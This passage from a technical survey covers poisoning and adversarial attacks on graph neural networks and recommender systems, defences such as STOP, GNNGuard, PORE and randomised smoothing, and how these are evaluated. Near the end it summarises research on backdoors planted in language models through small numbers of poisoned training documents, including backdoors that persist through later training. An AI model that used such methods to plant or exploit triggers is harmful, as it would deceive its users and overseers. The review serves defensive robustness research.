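Lai and colleagues report that PDR greatly weakened their own attack, MetaC, and still worked when the platform had identified only 30% of the fake users. MetaC uses full knowledge of the data and the recommender to choose the items and the star ratings. But the training loss it simulates leaves out the fraud detector, so an attack also designed to evade the detector might do better.

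Newer attacks use very few accounts and imitate real users closely. Feng, Yang and colleagues designed a detector called STOP to catch these attacks in *Is There A Bottom Line for Poisoning?*. It links users who have rated at least ten of the same items, discards links that look coincidental, and separates lasting similarities from short bursts of joint activity. A neural network then represents each user as a point, and STOP draws two spheres around a common centre. It treats users between the spheres as normal, those outside the outer sphere as too unusual, and those inside the inner sphere as too typical. The fake users from Qiao and colleagues' diffusion model might fall into this last group.

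In tests against seven attacks on three datasets, the detector STOP found nearly all the fake users in almost every case, and on average flagged no more than 1% of the real ones. An older detector, CNN-BAG, caught all 60 fake users in a random attack on MovieLens, but it also flagged 10% of the 5,950 real users, or about ten for every fake one.

STOP can still miss very small attacks. With three fake accounts among 2,848 users on Douban, it missed all three in four of the attacks. Feng and colleagues argue that such small attacks do little damage, but they judge this by the recommender's overall performance, which can stay almost the same while one item gains many viewers.

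STOP may also be hard to set up on a real platform. One of its thresholds is set to 0.5, and any higher value reduced the detection rate to zero in the published tests. A platform without a known attack to tune on would struggle to find the right value. STOP also compares every pair of users, or about 500 billion pairs for a million users.

Feng and colleagues also ran STOP on a million unlabelled ratings of Amazon books, and it flagged 11 people. One had given 14 of 22 books full marks and explained the only low rating with "Wish for a better ending". An ordinary reader could have written that, and Feng and colleagues accept that such patterns may have innocent explanations.

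### Cleaning suspicious edges

Other defences, such as GNNGuard and Pro-GNN (both from 2020), look for suspicious edges instead of suspicious accounts. In each round of a GNN, GNNGuard compares the vectors of neighbouring nodes and filters out edges between dissimilar ones. Pro-GNN learns a new adjacency matrix along with the model. It penalises this matrix for differing from the original, having many edges, joining nodes with different features, and having a high rank. A matrix has a low rank if a few patterns, such as communities, describe it completely, so stray edges between communities tend to raise the rank.

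These methods assume that attackers link dissimilar nodes. Many attacks do, but many genuine links also join dissimilar nodes. Suppose a platform deletes friendships between people whose interests have a Jaccard similarity below 0.1. Ana lists hiking, chess and jazz, Ben lists hiking, chess and film, and Cleo lists only cooking. Ana and Ben share two of four interests, so their friendship stays. Ana and Cleo share none, so the filter deletes their friendship even though it is genuine. This helps to hide Ana's friendship with Dan, just as if Ana had dropped Cleo on purpose. A spammer who wants to be linked to Ana can get past the filter by listing chess.

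These defences do the most harm in heterophilous networks, where neighbours tend to belong to different categories. Ngo and colleagues found that GNNGuard deleted every edge of one such network, Chameleon. Every attack then had a success rate of zero, because changing edges can't affect a model that no longer uses any. GNNGuard would therefore look like a perfect defence if attack success were the only measure.

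### Training on simulated attacks

Adversarial training exposes a model to manipulation while it learns. One version for recommenders disturbs the model's parameters at every training step and then adjusts them to keep the error low anyway. In its worst-case form, it aims to

minimise, over θ, the largest value of L(θ + δ) for any disturbance δ of length at most ε.

Suppose Ana's vector is (2, 1), the lamp's is (2, 1) and the kettle's is (1, 2). The lamp scores 5 and the kettle 4, so the lamp leads by 1. The difference between the items' vectors has length √2, so moving Ana's vector by 0.5 can shrink the lead by at most 0.71, which keeps the lamp ahead. Moving it by 1 can shrink the lead by 1.41, which puts the kettle first. Training with ε = 1 would therefore push the model towards a larger lead. PamaCF, a method of this type, varies the size of the disturbance from user to user.

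The assumption is that fake accounts move the embeddings only a short distance, which is doubtful for unpopular items. In the earlier LightGCN example, ten fake users supplied 80% of the weight in an item's new vector. A larger ε covers larger shifts but may leave the model less able to fit individual users' tastes.

A different version, APT, adds its own invented users during training. Lai and colleagues describe this approach as using influence functions, which estimate how a training example affects the finished model, to choose users that make the model more robust. They consider it hard to extend to GNN recommenders because the estimate requires a very large table of second derivatives. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, both kinds of training weakened SharpAP, but neither stopped it.

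### Attackers who know the defence

A defence can look strong only because the attack used to test it wasn't designed to defeat it. Suppose an attack planned on an ordinary GNN adds ten edges, and a similarity filter removes nine of them. The experiment then tests the model against only one added edge. An attacker who knew about the filter would have chosen ten edges that pass it.

In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) tested defences for node classification against adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account. They sorted 49 published defences by type and chose seven, including GNNGuard and Pro-GNN, before running any experiments. They then designed the attacks, giving the attacker full knowledge of the model and data.

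For attacks on the whole graph, they plotted accuracy against the number of changed edges and measured the area between this curve and the accuracy of a model that ignores the graph. Once accuracy falls below that model's, the defender is better off discarding the graph. For attacks on single nodes, they used the whole area under the curve. The adaptive attacks lowered these scores by 40% on average compared with attacks planned on an ordinary GNN. Under the strongest attacks on the whole graph, almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GNN.

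When the defences' published settings proved weak, Mujkanovic and colleagues searched for settings that resisted the attacks better without lowering accuracy on the unaltered graph. They tuned the undefended GNN in the same way, which may partly explain why it did so well.

Planning an adaptive attack often requires a substitute for the part of the defence that obstructs it. SVD-GCN, one of the seven defences, gives the GNN a low-rank approximation of the adjacency matrix. Many added edges disappear in the approximation, and the gradient through it is too unstable to be useful. Mujkanovic and colleagues noticed that edges aligned with the graph's main patterns survive, so they weighted each possible edge by how well it aligned and used those weights in place of the approximation. They then tested the chosen edges on the complete defence. Changes equal to 2% of the edges in the citation network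 Cora ML reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy to below 24%.

The first attacks on Pro-GNN worked only if the model was retrained from the same random starting point, so the team planned the changes against several copies with different starting points. A first working attack on SVD-GCN took about three days, and one on a simple similarity filter took half an hour. The team argues that anyone who proposes a defence should make a reasonable effort to break it.

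The team also published the altered graphs, so that others can quickly check a new defence. If any of these graphs defeats it, the defence isn't robust in the worst case. Passing is weaker evidence, because defences have different weak points. For example, connecting targets to high-degree nodes worked especially well against SVD-GCN, while deleting edges worked well against GNNGuard. Even a custom attack gives only an upper limit on robustness. None of the seven defences uses adversarial training, so the study doesn't show how robust that method is.

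### The 2026 benchmark

Ngo and colleagues compared attacks and defences in a setting where neither side knows the other's method. Their benchmark, also on node classification, involved more than 453,000 training runs on six datasets. It covered seven attacks, including a simple baseline of their own.

Earlier studies often used different data splits, model settings and targets, so a new attack could look better because its test was easier. Ngo and colleagues used the same five random splits for every method and repeated each test three times per split. They tuned both the target models and the attackers' surrogates on validation data, as a company would before deploying a model. Each test had 50 targets that varied in degree and in the model's confidence.

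The tuning alone changed some results considerably. Tuned models were generally easier to attack than models with fixed settings on the citation networks Cora and CiteSeer, but some were harder to attack on a third, PubMed.

The ranking of attacks also depended on the kind of network. The table gives each attack's average rank among the seven on undefended models, where 1 is the most effective:

| Attack | Neighbours mostly alike | Neighbours mostly different |
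|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 1.64 | 5.48 |
| FGA (a simple gradient attack) | 3.10 | 1.92 |
| Simple baseline | 6.27 | 2.33 |

Nettack, the 2018 attack by Zügner and colleagues, was the best attack on networks where neighbours are mostly alike, such as citation networks, and the second worst on the others. Tests on citation networks alone would not have shown this difference.

The baseline chooses which edges to change from the degrees and features of nodes, without a surrogate or a gradient. It did poorly against undefended models on the citation networks but kept up surprisingly well once the models had a defence. The next table shows the percentage of targets misclassified after one changed edge, with the trained model held fixed. PR-BCD is a gradient attack designed for large graphs:

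| Network and model | Baseline | Nettack | PR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, no defence | 13.2% | 29.6% | 32.1% |
| Cora, GNNGuard | 6.3% | 6.8% | 8.1% |
| CiteSeer, no defence | 15.2% | 28.1% | 34.5% |
| CiteSeer, GNNGuard | 4.7% | 4.7% | 3.1% |
| PubMed, no defence | 10.9% | 33.7% | 29.6% |
| PubMed, GNNGuard | 6.5% | 2.9% | 4.3% |

Across the defended models on these networks, the baseline had the highest success rate in 19 of 45 evasion settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings. Much of the sophisticated attacks' advantage seems to come from weaknesses of undefended models. Many of the differences between attacks under GNNGuard are smaller than the variation between runs, so they don't show which attack is best.

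GNNGuard was the strongest defence on the citation networks, which seems to conflict with the results of Mujkanovic and colleagues. The difference probably comes mostly from what the attacker knows. Ngo and colleagues included a version of PR-BCD that optimises its changes directly against the defended model, and it differed only slightly from the ordinary version. But they left out attacks designed to exploit a particular defence's weak points, and Mujkanovic and colleagues warn that applying a standard gradient attack to a defended model may still be a weak test. GNNGuard may therefore help against an outsider who doesn't know about it, but the benchmark doesn't show that it would stop an attacker who does.

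Graph size is another limitation. On a citation network of 169,343 papers, only three of the attacks and two of the undefended models finished within the 120-hour limit per run. Most of the attacks in the benchmark would be impractical on a large social platform without major changes.

### Applying these standards to recommenders

Results on node classification don't transfer directly to link prediction, where deleting a suspicious edge can remove evidence for the link being predicted, or to recommendation, where the attacker usually adds whole accounts. The same testing standards apply, though. Researchers should tune the undefended model as much as the defended one and give every attack the same number of accounts and ratings. They should test on several kinds of data, include an attacker who knows the defence, and report how much the defence worsens performance when there is no attack.

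Wang and colleagues, who found that contrastive training can help attackers, compared four recommender defences in a way that meets some of these standards. Their own defence, SIM, looks for suspicious items instead of users. It compresses the table of item embeddings, flags items that the compressed version reproduces badly, and pushes each flagged item away from the users most similar to it. BOD and DCF are general methods for handling noisy data. The table shows results for a contrastive recommender under their CLeaR attack, with fake users equal to 1% of real ones. Recall is the share of a user's hidden items that appear in the top 50:

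| Defence | Douban: hit ratio | Douban: recall | Epinions: hit ratio | Epinions: recall | Gowalla: hit ratio | Gowalla: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36% | 14.7% | 1.64% | 23.9% | 0.15% | 18.8% |
| GraphRfi | 0.03% | 14.5% | 1.48% | 24.0% | 0.05% | 19.0% |
| BOD | 0.28% | 14.4% | 1.62% | 24.5% | 0.13% | 19.0% |
| DCF | 0.22% | 14.6% | 1.58% | 24.4% | 0.13% | 19.2% |
| SIM | 0% | 14.9% | 1.44% | 24.1% | 0.03% | 19.4% |

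SIM's success depended heavily on which of the three datasets it was tested on. On Douban, where the attack had reached only about ten people, SIM removed the targets from every list. On Epinions, it only reduced the number of people reached from about 770 to about 670. Wang and colleagues suggest that Epinions has too few interactions per user for SIM to separate the targets from their likely audience without also breaking up genuine matches.

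Across six attacks and three datasets, GraphRfi's recall was slightly higher than the undefended model's in 17 of 18 cases, although they also write that it sacrifices accuracy. A fairer criticism would be that the other defences usually improved recall more. Lai and colleagues showed that GraphRfi's results also depend on how many fake accounts have correct labels.

None of the six attacks is designed to evade SIM. An attacker who knew about it could look for fake profiles that promote the target while keeping the target's embedding easy to compress. The comparison measures recall only on poisoned data, so it doesn't show how the defences would affect recall on a platform that isn't under attack.

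Average recall can also hide losses to a few honest sellers. When Wang and colleagues deleted every flagged item instead of pushing it away from users, all ten targets disappeared but recommendations became much worse, so the flags must have covered many legitimate products. Pushing flagged items away, as SIM does, keeps those products in the catalogue but makes them harder for their most likely buyers to find.

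## Proofs that a bounded attack cannot change the output

A defence that withstands every known attack may fail against the next one, as Mujkanovic and colleagues showed with adaptive attacks. A robustness certificate replaces testing with a proof. *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation* (2020) defines a classifier as certifiably robust if it provably gives the same label after an attacker adds or deletes at most K edges. K can differ between predictions, so a model may have a strong guarantee for one node and none for its neighbour.

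A successful attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case damage, and a certificate gives an upper bound. The exact worst case is often NP-hard to find, so most certificates use a conservative estimate. A prediction can therefore be robust even if it has no certificate.

The gap between the two can be wide. Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Node-aware Bi-smoothing*, measured it for a GNN that sorts papers in the citation network Cora-ML by topic. The attacker could add fake papers with up to five links each:

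| Fake papers | Undefended GNN: correct under a known attack | Defended GNN: correct under the same attack | Defended GNN: provably correct under any such attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81.5% | 77.8% | 53.3% |
| 30 | 81.5% | 77.5% | 30.0% |
| 50 | 76.4% | 76.2% | 2.1% |

The known attack was not a demanding test, since the undefended GNN did at least as well against it as the defended one. With different settings, the defended GNN was about 80% accurate under attack, but the proof covered none of its predictions.

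### Recommenders that vote

For recommenders, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PORE*, obtain a guarantee from voting. Their method works with any recommendation algorithm:

1. Draw a random subset of users and train a recommender on their ratings alone.
2. Repeat this many times. Jia and colleagues normally trained 100,000 recommenders.
3. For each user, count how many recommenders suggest each item, and show the items with the most votes.

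A fake user can influence only the recommenders whose subset includes it. Suppose a shop has 1,000 real users and five fake ones, and each subset has 50 users. The chance that a subset contains no fake user is

(951 · 952 · 953 · 954 · 955) / (1001 · 1002 · 1003 · 1004 · 1005) ≈ 0.77.

Before the attack, 80% of the recommenders suggest a lamp to Ana and 30% suggest a kettle. Those shares still hold among the clean subsets, which are random samples of real users. The lamp therefore keeps at least 0.77 × 80%, or 62% of the votes. The kettle gets 0.77 × 30% from the clean subsets and at most all of the other 23%, which makes 46%. The lamp stays ahead whatever the fake users rate. (A recommender can vote only for users in its own subset, but allowing for this changes the figures by less than a percentage point.)

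With 20 fake users, 36% of the subsets are clean. The lamp's share of the votes could fall to 29% and the kettle's could rise to 75%, so the proof no longer rules out a successful attack. If each subset had ten users, 82% of subsets would be clean, but ten people's ratings are a poor basis for recommendations.

For a whole list, Jia and colleagues calculate how many items from a chosen set, such as films the user is known to like, are guaranteed to stay in the top ten. Their calculation relies on each contaminated recommender having a limited number of votes. If each recommender suggests one item, the contaminated 23% can lift one rival by 23 points or two by 11.5 points each, but not every rival by 23. An earlier voting method for classifiers considers each rival separately and gives much weaker guarantees when applied to recommenders.

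Voting cost little accuracy when there was no attack. The table shows the share of ten recommendations that matched films in users' hidden ratings:

| Data | Algorithm | Single recommender | PORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, 943 users | Item-based | 33.1% | 33.3% |
| MovieLens, 943 users | BPR | 35.0% | 35.2% |
| MovieLens, 6,040 users | Item-based | 27.0% | 26.3% |
| MovieLens, 6,040 users | BPR | 32.4% | 36.3% |

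These tests used subsets of 300 and 1,000 users, larger than the 200 and 500 that Jia and colleagues normally used to calculate guarantees. But they report that subset size made little difference to accuracy when there was no attack.

The guarantees themselves shrink quickly. With subsets of 200 from the smaller dataset, three fake users leave 49% of the subsets clean and ten leave only 9%. Lai and colleagues later compared PORE with their own method on the same dataset. The table gives the share of ten recommendations that must match users' hidden ratings, whatever the attacker does:

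| Fake users | PORE | Lai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.3% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 1.5% | 1.8% |

The starting figures are lower than in PORE's own tests, probably because Lai and colleagues hid fewer ratings. With ten fake users, about 1% of the number of real users and a common proportion in attack experiments, PORE guarantees an average of 0.15 matching films per list, down from two. Fang and colleagues' optimised attack used about as many fake users on a dataset of the same size, and got its target onto the lists of fewer than 1% of users. Their recommender was different, but the comparison suggests that the guaranteed minimum is far below the number of matching films that would remain under known attacks.

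Part of the reason is that PORE assumes a very strong attacker, who knows everything about the recommender and whose fake users can rate every item. One such user could add 1,682 ratings, equal to 1.7% of the number of real ones, and would be easy to spot. Lai and colleagues allowed each fake user only ten ratings, which helps explain their better figures.

### Random noise in the graph

Randomised smoothing also relies on voting, but it varies the graph instead of the set of users. *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* gave the first certificate for GNNs against changed edges, but it applied to a small class of models. A year later, *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) used smoothing to certify any GNN against evasion. The method makes many noisy copies of the graph, runs the trained model on each, and takes the majority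 answer.

The noise deletes each existing edge with probability p₋ and adds each missing one with probability p₊. Using a single probability for both would add too many false edges to a sparse graph. In Cora-ML, where a paper has about six links on average, adding 1% of the missing links would give each paper about 28 false ones. Bojchevski and colleagues therefore made p₊ very small. In one test, they set p₊ to 0.00002 and p₋ to 0.4.

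The proof uses the overlap between noisy copies of the original graph and noisy copies of the attacked one. Suppose the noise only deletes edges, each with probability p₋ = 0.8, and the model assigns the right category for 95% of the noisy copies of the original graph.

- If the attacker adds two edges, the noise removes both from 64% of the copies. Those look just like copies of the original graph, so the right category keeps at least 0.64 × 95%, or 61% of the votes. With three added edges the minimum is 49%, and the guarantee fails.
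- If the attacker deletes ten edges, about 10.7% of the original copies already lacked all ten. At worst, all the wrong votes (5% of the total) came from that group, where they would make up 47%. The right category still wins with 53%. With 11 deletions the guarantee fails.

The same noise protects against ten deletions but only two additions. Bojchevski and colleagues saw a similar imbalance when they certified changes to the words in Cora-ML papers. With these two probabilities, the average prediction was safe against 18.7 deleted words but only 2.1 added ones. They also found that added edges were the hardest change to certify, which is a problem for recommenders because fake accounts work by adding edges.

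Lai and colleagues reduced this problem by deleting whole nodes as well as edges. Suppose ten fake accounts with five links each add 50 edges. Deleting 90% of edges at random removes all 50 from only 0.5% of the noisy copies, while deleting 90% of nodes and then a tenth of the remaining edges removes them all from 68%. To cover poisoning, they train a new model on every noisy copy, which takes far more computation than running one trained model many times.

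These guarantees are statistical because nobody can run the model on every possible noisy copy of the graph. Bojchevski and colleagues used a million copies and a 99% confidence level. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) uses the same method to evaluate GNNs that get their node features from language models, after an attack has poisoned the graph.

### Newer certificates against poisoning

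Other certificates avoid this uncertainty by using a fixed rule to divide the training graph. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) introduced PGNNCert, which covers changes to nodes, edges and features. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* that PGNNCert's guarantees against changed edges were worthless in practice, because a model that ignores edges, and so is immune to such changes, was more accurate.

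ST-GPA uses a hash of the two end nodes' features to assign each edge to one of k groups. It trains a GNN on each group and outputs the most common prediction. Adding or deleting an edge changes only one group, so it can change only one GNN's prediction. If 500 of 800 GNNs predict one topic and 300 predict another, the lead is 200, and each changed prediction can reduce it by two. The attacker therefore has to add or delete at least 100 edges to overturn the result.

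Cora-ML has only 7,981 edges, so dividing them into 800 groups leaves about ten per group. In tests by Gosch and colleagues, simple voting was less accurate than a model without edges once there were more than about 30 groups. ST-GPA therefore adds predicted edges to each group. It trains a first GNN on the group, connects papers that this GNN confidently assigns to the same topic, and trains a second GNN on the expanded graph.

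This raised accuracy enough to make the guarantees useful, but there is little room for improvement. On Cora-ML, a model that ignores edges gets 74.0% of topics right and a standard GNN gets 78.8%. On CiteSeer, the model that ignores edges does better, at 70.4% against 67.5%. ST-GPA also assumes that neighbours tend to belong to the same category, and predicting the extra edges takes too much computation for a citation network of 169,343 papers.

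### Guarantees for link prediction

ST-GPA predicts links as an intermediate step, but its guarantee covers only the predicted topics of papers. PORE covers one kind of link prediction, between users and items. For link prediction by common neighbours, a guarantee against deletions requires only counting.

For knowledge graphs, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proposes a certificate for TransE and two other embedding models. It keeps each fact with probability p, makes many random subgraphs this way, and takes a majority vote. If the winning answer has a vote share of v, the paper states that no attack can change it with up to

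ln(v / (1 − v)) / (2 · |ln(1 − p)|)

changed facts. For v = 0.9 and p = 0.5 this is about 1.6, so the answer should be safe against any single change.

That bound is too generous for added facts. A new fact enters half of the subgraphs, and in the other half the right answer still gets 90%, which is 45% of all votes. If the new fact changes the answer in every subgraph that contains it, a wrong answer can win with 55%. The formula can't exclude this case because it doesn't depend on how the embedding model works. For one deleted fact, the right answer does keep at least 80% of the votes.

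*The Deterministic Horizon* also cites work by Song and colleagues that uses randomised smoothing to evaluate another defence for knowledge-graph embeddings.

In principle, smoothing could also certify a trained predictor of friendships, since smoothing needs only a yes-or-no answer for each pair. But the noise would destroy much of the evidence, because a shared friend counts only if both friendships survive. If the noise deletes each friendship with probability p₋ = 0.4, a pair with ten shared friends would keep 3.6 of them on average, and with p₋ = 0.8 only 0.4. A certified "yes" also wouldn't guarantee a place near the top of a ranked list, because the attacker could raise other pairs' scores.

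### Small budgets and changes the proofs don't cover

Many attacks make far more changes than these guarantees cover. The guarantee in the smoothing example did not cover even three added edges, whereas Chen and colleagues allowed an average of 10 to 190 changes per target link in their attack on the graph auto-encoder. Guaranteeing the output against more changes usually requires more noise or smaller subsets, which tend to reduce accuracy.

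A certificate also covers only the changes in its threat model. PORE's proof assumes that real users' ratings stay the same, so it doesn't apply to a seller who bribes existing customers with vouchers. ST-GPA assumes a fixed set of nodes with unaltered features, which excludes new accounts.

PORE doesn't limit the promotion of a target item either. If three of Ana's ten recommendations are guaranteed to stay, the kettle's maker could still get the kettle into one of the other seven places. Jia and colleagues leave this problem to future work, but counting votes in the same way can help. In the example with five fake users, an item with no votes from clean subsets can get at most 23%, so it can't enter a list whose ten items all keep more than that.

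PORE's calculation also assumes the existing ratings are clean, but a real platform may already have fake accounts it hasn't found. Bojchevski and colleagues suggest applying smoothing in reverse. If deleting up to ten edges from the observed graph can't change a prediction, and an attacker has added no more than ten, the model would make the same prediction on the clean graph. The operator doesn't have to know which edges are false and needs only a guarantee against deletions, which is the easier kind to obtain.

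## How graph attacks compare with adversarial examples and data poisoning elsewhere

Randomised smoothing works on both images and graphs, and many attacks on graphs have a counterpart in image recognition. An adversarial image has been changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Poisoning a graph also resembles planting documents in a language model's training text.

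### The shared problem

Attackers of both images and graphs look for the most damaging change within a budget. For images, the budget usually limits how far each pixel can change, and attackers use the gradient to choose the direction. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. Shifting every pixel by 0.01 in the harmful direction changes the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, although no single pixel looks different. Attackers who can't see the model design the attack on a surrogate model, as they do for graphs, because images that fool one model often fool another.

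*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that adversarial changes to inputs can reduce a classifier to random guessing, even on tasks where it normally outperforms people. *Position* (2025), an essay on research into these attacks, argues that progress has been slow even on this "toy" problem, and that language models are harder to secure because they have no single well-defined task.

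Some attacks on link prediction are almost the same as attacks on images. Godziszewski and colleagues studied a predictor that compares people's attributes. If the attributes are numeric and the attacker wants to hide one link by altering one person's profile, the standard gradient methods for attacking images apply. The problem changes when the attacker wants to hide several links at once and also has to choose whose profiles to alter.

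### Edges can't change slightly

An attacker can make a pixel 1% brighter, but can only add or remove a link between two people. Many gradient attacks get around this by treating each edge as a number between 0 and 1 and rounding at the end. Suppose a platform predicts links by counting common neighbours, and an attacker opens a fake account, Hal, to make it link Ana and Dan. Hal's contribution to their score is the product of two entries in the adjacency matrix, Ana–Hal and Dan–Hal. Both start at 0, so the gradient for each is also 0 and does not show that adding both edges would raise the score by 1. If the attacker starts both entries at 0.4 instead, Hal contributes 0.16, but rounding turns both back into 0.

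In *EvA*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) found similar problems in GNNs. Two changes that each push a prediction one way can push it the other way when combined. Their attack therefore searches without gradients. It starts with random sets of edge changes, measures the model's accuracy under each, and then repeatedly keeps, combines and randomly alters the most damaging sets. On average, it caused an additional drop in accuracy of about 11% compared with the best previous attack. A GNN that resists gradient attacks may therefore be less robust than it seems. However, the search needs new predictions for every candidate set, and an outsider would have to know the correct answers to measure accuracy.

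### One change alters many predictions

Altering one photograph doesn't affect how a trained classifier labels another. On a graph, if Ana is one of two neighbours that Ben and Cleo share and she drops Ben, the common-neighbours score of Ben and Cleo also falls from 2 to 1. Zügner and colleagues pointed out that this dependence may make a prediction based on many nodes harder to disrupt, but it also means that one altered node can affect many predictions.

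Graph attackers are also restricted because everyone on a platform shares one graph, whereas an attacker using images can prepare a separate one for each target. Experiments often ignore this restriction. For example, *TrustGLM* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) made a new altered copy of the graph for each target in its targeted attacks. Success rates measured this way show how many targets an attacker could hit one at a time, not how many targets it could hit at once with one graph.

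### Training data that are also the input

Researchers normally test an image classifier on images it has never seen, but a link predictor often trains on the same graph whose missing links it has to predict. If a user deletes a friendship, the deletion is an evasion attack on the current model and becomes a poisoning attack once the model retrains. *Task and Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) argues that evasion is easier to launch because it relies only on the test data, and gives friend recommendation as an example. That advantage is small when the training and test data are the same graph.

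The overlap can also make a defence look better than it is. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* proves that a model can achieve perfect robustness to evasion by memorising the original graph and predicting from that copy instead of the graph it receives. No evasion attack can then change its output, and its accuracy on the original graph stays the same. This method doesn't work for image classifiers, which have to classify new images. On a social platform, the model's predictions would also not take into account any friendships formed since training.

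Real models can come close to doing this. Earlier work had credited adversarial training with making GNNs more robust, but *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* traced most of the gain to self-training, in which a first model labels the nodes whose category is unknown and a second model learns from those labels. The first model labeled the test nodes using the unaltered graph, so the second model could memorize those labels. One flexible GNN kept almost constant accuracy under severe attacks because it had learned to behave like a model that ignores edges.

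When the researchers removed the test nodes from the training graph, this shortcut no longer worked. Adversarial training still helped the flexible GNN. On the citation network Cora-ML, attacks reduced its accuracy by about a quarter as much as they did with standard training.

### When the right answer changes

People can see whether an altered picture of a cat still shows a cat. For graphs, Gosch and colleagues replaced this human judgment with a calculation of each node's most likely category. In their synthetic graphs, which have two categories, a node links to each member of its own category with a probability of 0.63% and to each member of the other with a probability of 0.15%. Each neighbour therefore multiplies the odds that a node belongs to that neighbour's category by about 4.2 (0.63/0.15).

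If a node has three neighbours, all in category A, the odds for A are 4.2³, or about 74 to 1, before taking the node's features into account. If an attacker then links the node to four nodes in category B, the odds become 4.2 to 1 for B. If a model still predicts A, Gosch and colleagues call it over-robust.

The more the features reveal, the less the edges matter. The table shows how often added links to the other category changed a node's most likely category. The first two columns give the accuracy of the best possible classifier:

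| Accuracy, features only | Accuracy, features and links | 1 added link | 2 links | 3 links | 4 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50.8% | 89.7% | 14.3% | 35.9% | 58.5% | 76.5% |
| 68.4% | 91.7% | 9.1% | 25.7% | 46.8% | 66.6% |
| 92.6% | 97.4% | 1.9% | 6.2% | 14.3% | 25.7% |
| 99.3% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.7% | 3.4% |

The average node has about four links. In the second row, a model that never changed its answer after three added links would be wrong on nearly half of these altered graphs.

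Gosch and colleagues also calculated the share of a standard GNN's measured robustness that was over-robustness. With weak features and a budget equal to each node's degree, the share was 30.3% under a deliberately weak attack and 11.4% under Nettack. Label propagation, which passes known categories along the edges, reduced the 30.3% to 20.9% without lowering accuracy. When the attack was strong, correcting for over-robustness did not change the models' ranking, so ordinary comparisons can still show which model is more robust.

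On real data, the correct label after an attack is unknown. In the Cora-ML citation network, a typical paper with one link kept its predicted topic even after the attack added more than ten links to papers on another topic. Gosch and colleagues suspect that the predictions that withstand the most added links are over-robust, meaning that they stay the same even after the correct topic has changed.

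In link prediction, whether a score should change depends on why the edges changed. If Ana really stops seeing Ben and Cleo, she and Dan have fewer occasions to meet, so their tie may weaken and a lower score may be correct. If Ana only deletes the two friendships from the platform, nothing has changed between her and Dan. The graph is the same in both cases, so a predictor that uses only the current graph must give the same score. To tell the cases apart, it would need other evidence, such as an older copy of the graph or phone records.

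Fake accounts are a clearer case because the purchases that the kettle's maker invents are no evidence of what Ana wants. A recommender that switches from the lamp to the kettle has therefore made a mistake. A calculation like that of Gosch and colleagues would miss this because it treats every edge as genuine evidence. A better standard is what the recommender would have shown without the fake accounts. If a spammer instead hijacks an honest user's account, the right category for that account has changed, and a model that keeps its old answer is wrong.

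### Budgets as shares and as absolute numbers

Studies of recommenders usually state the number of fake users as a percentage of real ones. Work on language models shows that such percentages can be misleading. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text. They planted documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase, to teach the models to write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

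The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Keeping the share at 0.0035% would have meant using about 22 times as many documents as necessary on the largest model.

This finding may not apply to every kind of poisoning. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested planted public comments that favour one of two rivals. A model with 65 million parameters preferred the favoured rival 55.3% of the time without poisoning, 58.3% when 0.001% of its training text was poisoned, and 73.9% at 0.1%. The share and the number of comments rose together, so the results don't show which matters. The share could matter here because genuine opinions can offset planted ones, whereas nothing in ordinary text contradicts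 an invented trigger. The share is also the natural measure of poisoning when the harm is to a model's general quality, which *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studies.

Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors survive the later stages of training that turn a model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that some backdoors can survive when 0.1% of the training data is poisoned. In one test of a four-billion-parameter model, the backdoor still worked in 12.5% of attempts after all the later stages, but in only 0.1% with a different design of poisoned text.

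On graphs, an absolute number is the better unit for an attack on a particular link or person, and a percentage is better for an attack that aims to reach a given share of all users. The number of deletions needed to hide one pair from a common-neighbours score depends on how many friends the two share, not on the size of the network. Likewise, one fake account was enough to make the random-walk recommender show Ana the kettle. If the shop had 1,000 separate groups of four such shoppers, reaching Ana would still take one fake account, but reaching her counterpart in every group as well would take 1,000.

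Even a tiny percentage of a large dataset can be many examples, and poisoning them can be cheap. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, reports that about $60 would be enough to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images.

### Language models that read graphs

Some newer systems let a language model read a graph directly. Most tests of their security use node classification. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues attacked several of them, including LLaGA and GraphPrompter. LLaGA turns a node's neighbourhood into a sequence of vectors that the language model reads like words. GraphPrompter encodes the neighbourhood with a GNN and also gives the language model the node's own text. The table shows their accuracy after Nettack had changed edges, or after another attack, TextHoaxer, had replaced a few words with similar ones:

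| Data | Model | No attack | Edges changed | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | LLaGA | 87.8% | 50.0% | 46.7% |
| Cora | GraphPrompter | 67.7% | 60.5% | 41.5% |
| PubMed | LLaGA | 89.0% | 56.6% | 62.8% |
| PubMed | GraphPrompter | 94.4% | 94.1% | 72.2% |
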